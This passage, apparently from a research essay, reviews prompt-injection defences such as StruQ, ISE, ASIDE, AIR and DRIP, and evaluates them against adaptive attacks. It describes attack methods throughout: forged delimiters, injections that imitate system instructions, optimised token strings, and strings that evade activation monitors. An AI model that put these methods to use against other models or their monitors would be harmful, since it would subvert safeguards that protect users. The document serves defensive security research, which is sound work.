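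One of the paper's authors replied under his post that the probe only measures role perception and was never meant to control it. The author's causal argument rests on the agent trials, in which the command stayed the same while the template changed. Any factor other than role perception that explained the result would therefore have to vary with the real role tags, respond to false claims about the source, and affect compliance. The author argues that any such factor would be the role itself or part of it.

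A model could represent "this is something to act on" separately from "the user wrote this". Chat training would link the two, since models normally act on what users write, and a template that presents a command as a user's request could strengthen both representations. A probe trained on user tags might then partly measure whether the model treats the text as something to act on. This matters for the choice of defence because role embeddings would help a model that misidentifies the source, but might do little for one that identifies the source correctly and still treats the command as meant for it.

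### Style and tags almost always agree in training

The security researcher Bruce Schneier shared the study in a blog post, *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*. One reader objected that role tags put control signals in the same channel as the data. Another proposed adding a special character to every token of internal text and retraining the model. Both readers treated the results as evidence for the architectural explanation.

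The results show that reserved delimiters under current training are not enough to prevent role confusion, at least in these four models. The delimiters were present and correct, yet wording still influenced the role scores more than the delimiters did. But the missing-data explanation also predicts this.

In ordinary chat data, a passage's wording usually matches its role tag. Text tagged as reasoning, for example, reads like reasoning. Suppose wording alone identifies the role in 999 of 1,000 training passages. A model that relies on wording would then misidentify the role in only one passage per thousand, so training would do little to make it prioritize the tag. Passages with neutral wording would still train it to use the tag to some extent, which would explain why the probes could detect the tags in plain web text. Only examples in which the tag and wording conflict, and the right answer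 depends on the tag, would train the model to follow the tag over the wording.

OpenAI presumably trained gpt-oss on some examples of this kind, since it describes a ranking of roles for the model to apply. It does not say in the Harmony guide how many examples it used or how varied they were. Training on a few hundred familiar attacks could teach the model to recognise those attacks without changing its general reliance on wording.

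In their June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models can now mostly resist imitation reasoning. The models seem to detect it by its style, which differs from that of their own reasoning. The researchers worry that a model trained this way will also learn to discount its genuine reasoning. Further training has evidently made a known attack less successful, but that doesn't mean the models now track roles.

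Ye and colleagues did not test ISE or ASIDE. A model with added role vectors could still rely on wording if wording predicted the role in nearly every training example. Rotation might reduce this reliance, because user-like phrases inside tool output would have unfamiliar vectors.

A direct test would repeat Wu and colleagues' crossed comparison for ISE, adding training examples that put each style of text under every tag.

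## Security tests by attackers who know the defence

Most results so far come from fixed lists of attacks, which researchers wrote without studying the model under test. A real attacker can read about a defence, try an injection, look at the reply and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call such attackers adaptive and argue that a defence must withstand them to count as robust. They broke all 12 defences they examined, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attackers bypassed all eight defences they tried.

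### Why fixed attack lists overstate robustness

A model trained on injections may learn what attacks look like instead of which role the text comes from. It could pass a test with similar attacks either way.

In DRIP's ablations, the version trained on the original SEP injections did as well on the SEP test as the full design, but most optimised attacks against it succeeded. Liu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise the source of the injected requests, which differed from that of the genuine tasks.

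Fixed lists also give the attacker only one try per task. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures, and on some tasks every attempt may fail. Still, a 1% success rate on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

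### Forged delimiters

An attacker who knows how StruQ works would probably start with its delimiters. Chen and colleagues tested this attack on their own defence, using nine variants of the genuine headings in 208 tasks. The variants succeeded between 61% and 93% of the time against undefended models, and at most 1% of the time against StruQ. Changing the brackets or capitals in the reserved tokens' written forms never worked, although the genuine forms would have worked without the filter.

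*Robustness via Referencing* (2025), by contrast, reports that StruQ still fails against fake-completion attacks that weren't in its training. The paper proposes a rival defence, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, so poor tuning may explain the failure. But the paper's tests also hid injections in passages from question-answering datasets, which differ from the tasks StruQ was originally tested on, so the failure could be genuine.

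Attackers can't forge role labels that are applied as segment embeddings or rotations. However, the model can still respond to a fake heading that is correctly labelled, as the ISE model with text headings usually did.

### Text that imitates a trusted role

Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ without forging any delimiters. They trained a second language model to write text for the start of the data, with the same goal as in StruQ's original tests, which was to make the defended model print a fixed phrase. The attack used the defended model's replies and a score for each attempt, but did not need its weights. The attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts on each task and succeeded in every case they tested.

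Most of the attack attempts imitated system-level instructions in ordinary prose, so StruQ's filter had nothing to delete. The role probes suggested the same weakness in released models, where wording influenced the role scores more than the tags did. However, StruQ's training examples always put the injection at the end of the data, while this attacker put it at the start. Models trained this way are already weaker against a plain instruction at the start, so imitation may not fully explain the attack's success.

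The same team tested MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign for models that use tools. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an automated search succeeded 96% of the time. Against Spotlighting, which uses special delimiters and a prompt to direct the model's attention to trusted text, the attack success rate went from as low as 1% to above 95%. The researchers also ran a competition with 40 challenges and more than 500 participants. Together, the participants beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of them.

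Training on ranked instructions may not resist attacks much better, even when nobody has adapted the attack to the model. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained with its instruction hierarchy. An existing attack scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, where 1 is complete success. The paper concludes that the method is not effective against varied injections. That conclusion holds only if the injected text had a lower-ranked role than the task, because the hierarchy does not rank instructions within a single message.

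### How far attackers have tested ISE and ASIDE

The 12 defences did not include ISE, ASIDE, AIR or DRIP. Wu and colleagues ran the closest test for ISE themselves. GPT-4o, without access to the Llama 3 models' weights, repeatedly rewrote an injection in the data to make them output "hacked". The table compares robust accuracy (%) against these rewritten injections and against the fixed bare order. The percentages are consistent with a test on the usual 208 tasks.

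| Training set | Bare order, delimiters only | Bare order, with ISE | Rewritten, delimiters only | Rewritten, with ISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 64.4 | 82.2 | 39.9 | 57.2 |
| With system messages | 61.5 | 77.9 | 13.5 | 34.6 |
| With attacks | 83.7 | 87.0 | 65.4 | 69.7 |

Rewriting lowered every score by 17 to 48 points. But ISE's advantage stayed about the same, at 17, 21 and 4 points compared with 18, 16 and 3 before, so its benefit here isn't just resistance to one familiar sentence.

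Better training examples, which included attacks, improved robustness more than ISE did. Before ISE was added, the model trained with system messages and the model trained with attacks followed ordinary instructions about equally well, with AlpacaEval win rates of 77% and 79%. Against rewritten injections, ISE raised the robust accuracy of the system-message model from 13.5% to 34.6%, but the attack-trained model reached 65.4% without ISE. Adding ISE to the attack-trained model gained only another four points, which could be chance. The intermediate view predicts this pattern, although the best model still failed on 30% of the tasks.

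ASIDE's main evaluation contains no comparable test. Its eight benchmarks use fixed attacks, including some that people wrote while attacking other models, and don't include a search for text that works against the rotated embeddings. ASIDE's lower attack success rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the rotation or can't adapt to it.

### Optimised strings

An attacker with the model's weights can use a program to search for a string of tokens that makes the desired reply more likely. The string is often unreadable and need not imitate anyone. The table gives the success rates (%) of such attacks in the tests that each design's own developers ran. Chen and colleagues also ran the test on BIPIA.

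| Design | Model | Without the design | With the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Vicuna 7B | 100 | 100 |
| StruQ | Llama 7B | 97 | 58 |
| StruQ | Mistral 7B | 99 | 56 |
| AIR, supervised training | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 11.3 |
| AIR, preference training | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 2.8 |
| DRIP | Llama 8B | over 66 | 1.1 |
| DRIP | Mistral 7B | over 66 | 3.4 |

All of these tests drew on the same 208 Alpaca tasks and tried to make the model print "hacked". DRIP's exact figure for Llama is 1.06%, which isn't a whole number of tasks out of 208, so that attack may have run on fewer tasks. The attacks differed in strength, so the rows are not a ranking. Chen and colleagues gave their program 500 search steps, or about 256,000 queries, per task, while Kariyappa and Suh used at most 200 steps.

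More search might not reveal a weakness either. Nasr and colleagues consider attacks that optimise strings unreliable on language models and recommend searching over readable text instead. On StruQ, the optimised strings succeeded a little over half the time, while their attacker that wrote readable text always succeeded. The low attack success rates for AIR and DRIP could be partly due to the search getting stuck.

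DRIP's ablations give some reason to suspect that the optimised attack doesn't measure how well a model separates roles. The version with supervised training did much worse on the SEP test than the full design, yet the attack never succeeded against it. If the attack did measure role separation, this version should have been easier to break.

Attackers can also automate the search for readable injections without access to the model's weights. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an attacking language model that made about 100 queries per task succeeded 9% of the time against StruQ on Llama and 36% on Mistral, compared with 97% and 100% against the undefended models. Of the injections it generated against StruQ, 68% were closely related to the user's instruction. StruQ's training examples use randomly chosen tasks as injections, so few of them contain an injection that looks like part of the user's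 task.

Marking every token does not prevent any of these attacks, because the attacker still chooses tokens that influence the reply. AIR's repeated mark may be harder to overcome, but the rest of each vector still depends on the text.

These attacks have practical limits. Using the model's weights to search for an attack takes more than 100 times as much computation as the handwritten attacks, and an attacker who emails a stranger's assistant may never see the reply. But an attacker needs only one version of an attack to work, and can practise on a copy of an open model to find it.

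### What a broken defence says about the cause

An attack can succeed without the model ignoring the role mark. Wu and colleagues also tested ISE against adaptive jailbreaks, using 50 harmful requests. With or without ISE, none of the six models resisted more than two of the requests (robust accuracy of 0% to 4%). They acknowledge that ISE offers "limited robustness against adaptive attacks" and say they had not expected it to help here, since none of their training examples taught the models to resist jailbreaks.

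In a jailbreak, the user wrote the request and the software correctly labels it as user text, so the model can obey without mistaking anyone's role. These results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether ISE helps a model tell a user's text from an email's.

Neural networks that have no roles are vulnerable to optimised inputs. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and Nasr and colleagues treat prompt injection as an instance of the same problem. An optimised string that breaks ISE or AIR may exploit this general weakness. If so, its success wouldn't be evidence for or against the architectural explanation.

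Running the same attack under different labels would help show whether the model still uses the label during the attack. Suppose an optimised string succeeds 40% of the time when the software labels it as data. If it also succeeds 40% of the time when labelled as user text, the label has no measurable effect on that attack. If it succeeds 90% of the time as user text, the model was still using the label, and the attack partly overcame it. The label swaps on ISE and ASIDE tested this with ordinary injections and found that the labels did affect obedience.

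Role probes could also indicate whether the attack makes the model represent the string as user text. Their results would need careful checking, because optimised strings can also fool classifiers that read activations. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites a study in which such strings evaded detectors that monitor activations for signs that the model has drifted from its task.

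Readable attacks are more informative about role confusion, but not all of them depend on it. One successful injection in the tests by Nasr and colleagues presented the attacker's action as a necessary step before the user's request. A model could correctly identify that text as tool output and still follow it as a required part of the user's task, so a clearer role mark would not correct the mistake.

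StruQ's failure against imitated system instructions is closer to real role confusion, but all three explanations can account for it. StruQ may fail because it does not mark individual tokens (the architectural explanation), because its training examples contain no injections that pose as system messages (the missing-data explanation), or for both reasons (the intermediate view).

Comparisons between designs are more useful than any single failure. On Llama 3.1, AIR resisted attacks much better than delimiters did after the same supervised training. This is evidence that the role signal matters, provided that the attacker's search works equally well on both models. Repeating the comparison with an attacker that writes readable text would test that condition and show whether AIR helps against imitation.

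The training examples also need a stronger test. In image recognition, models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones, and Nasr and colleagues report that models became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against them throughout training. Researchers could train a standard network and a role-marked one in this way, then test both against new attackers. If the standard network resisted the attacks equally well, that would considerably strengthen the missing-data explanation.
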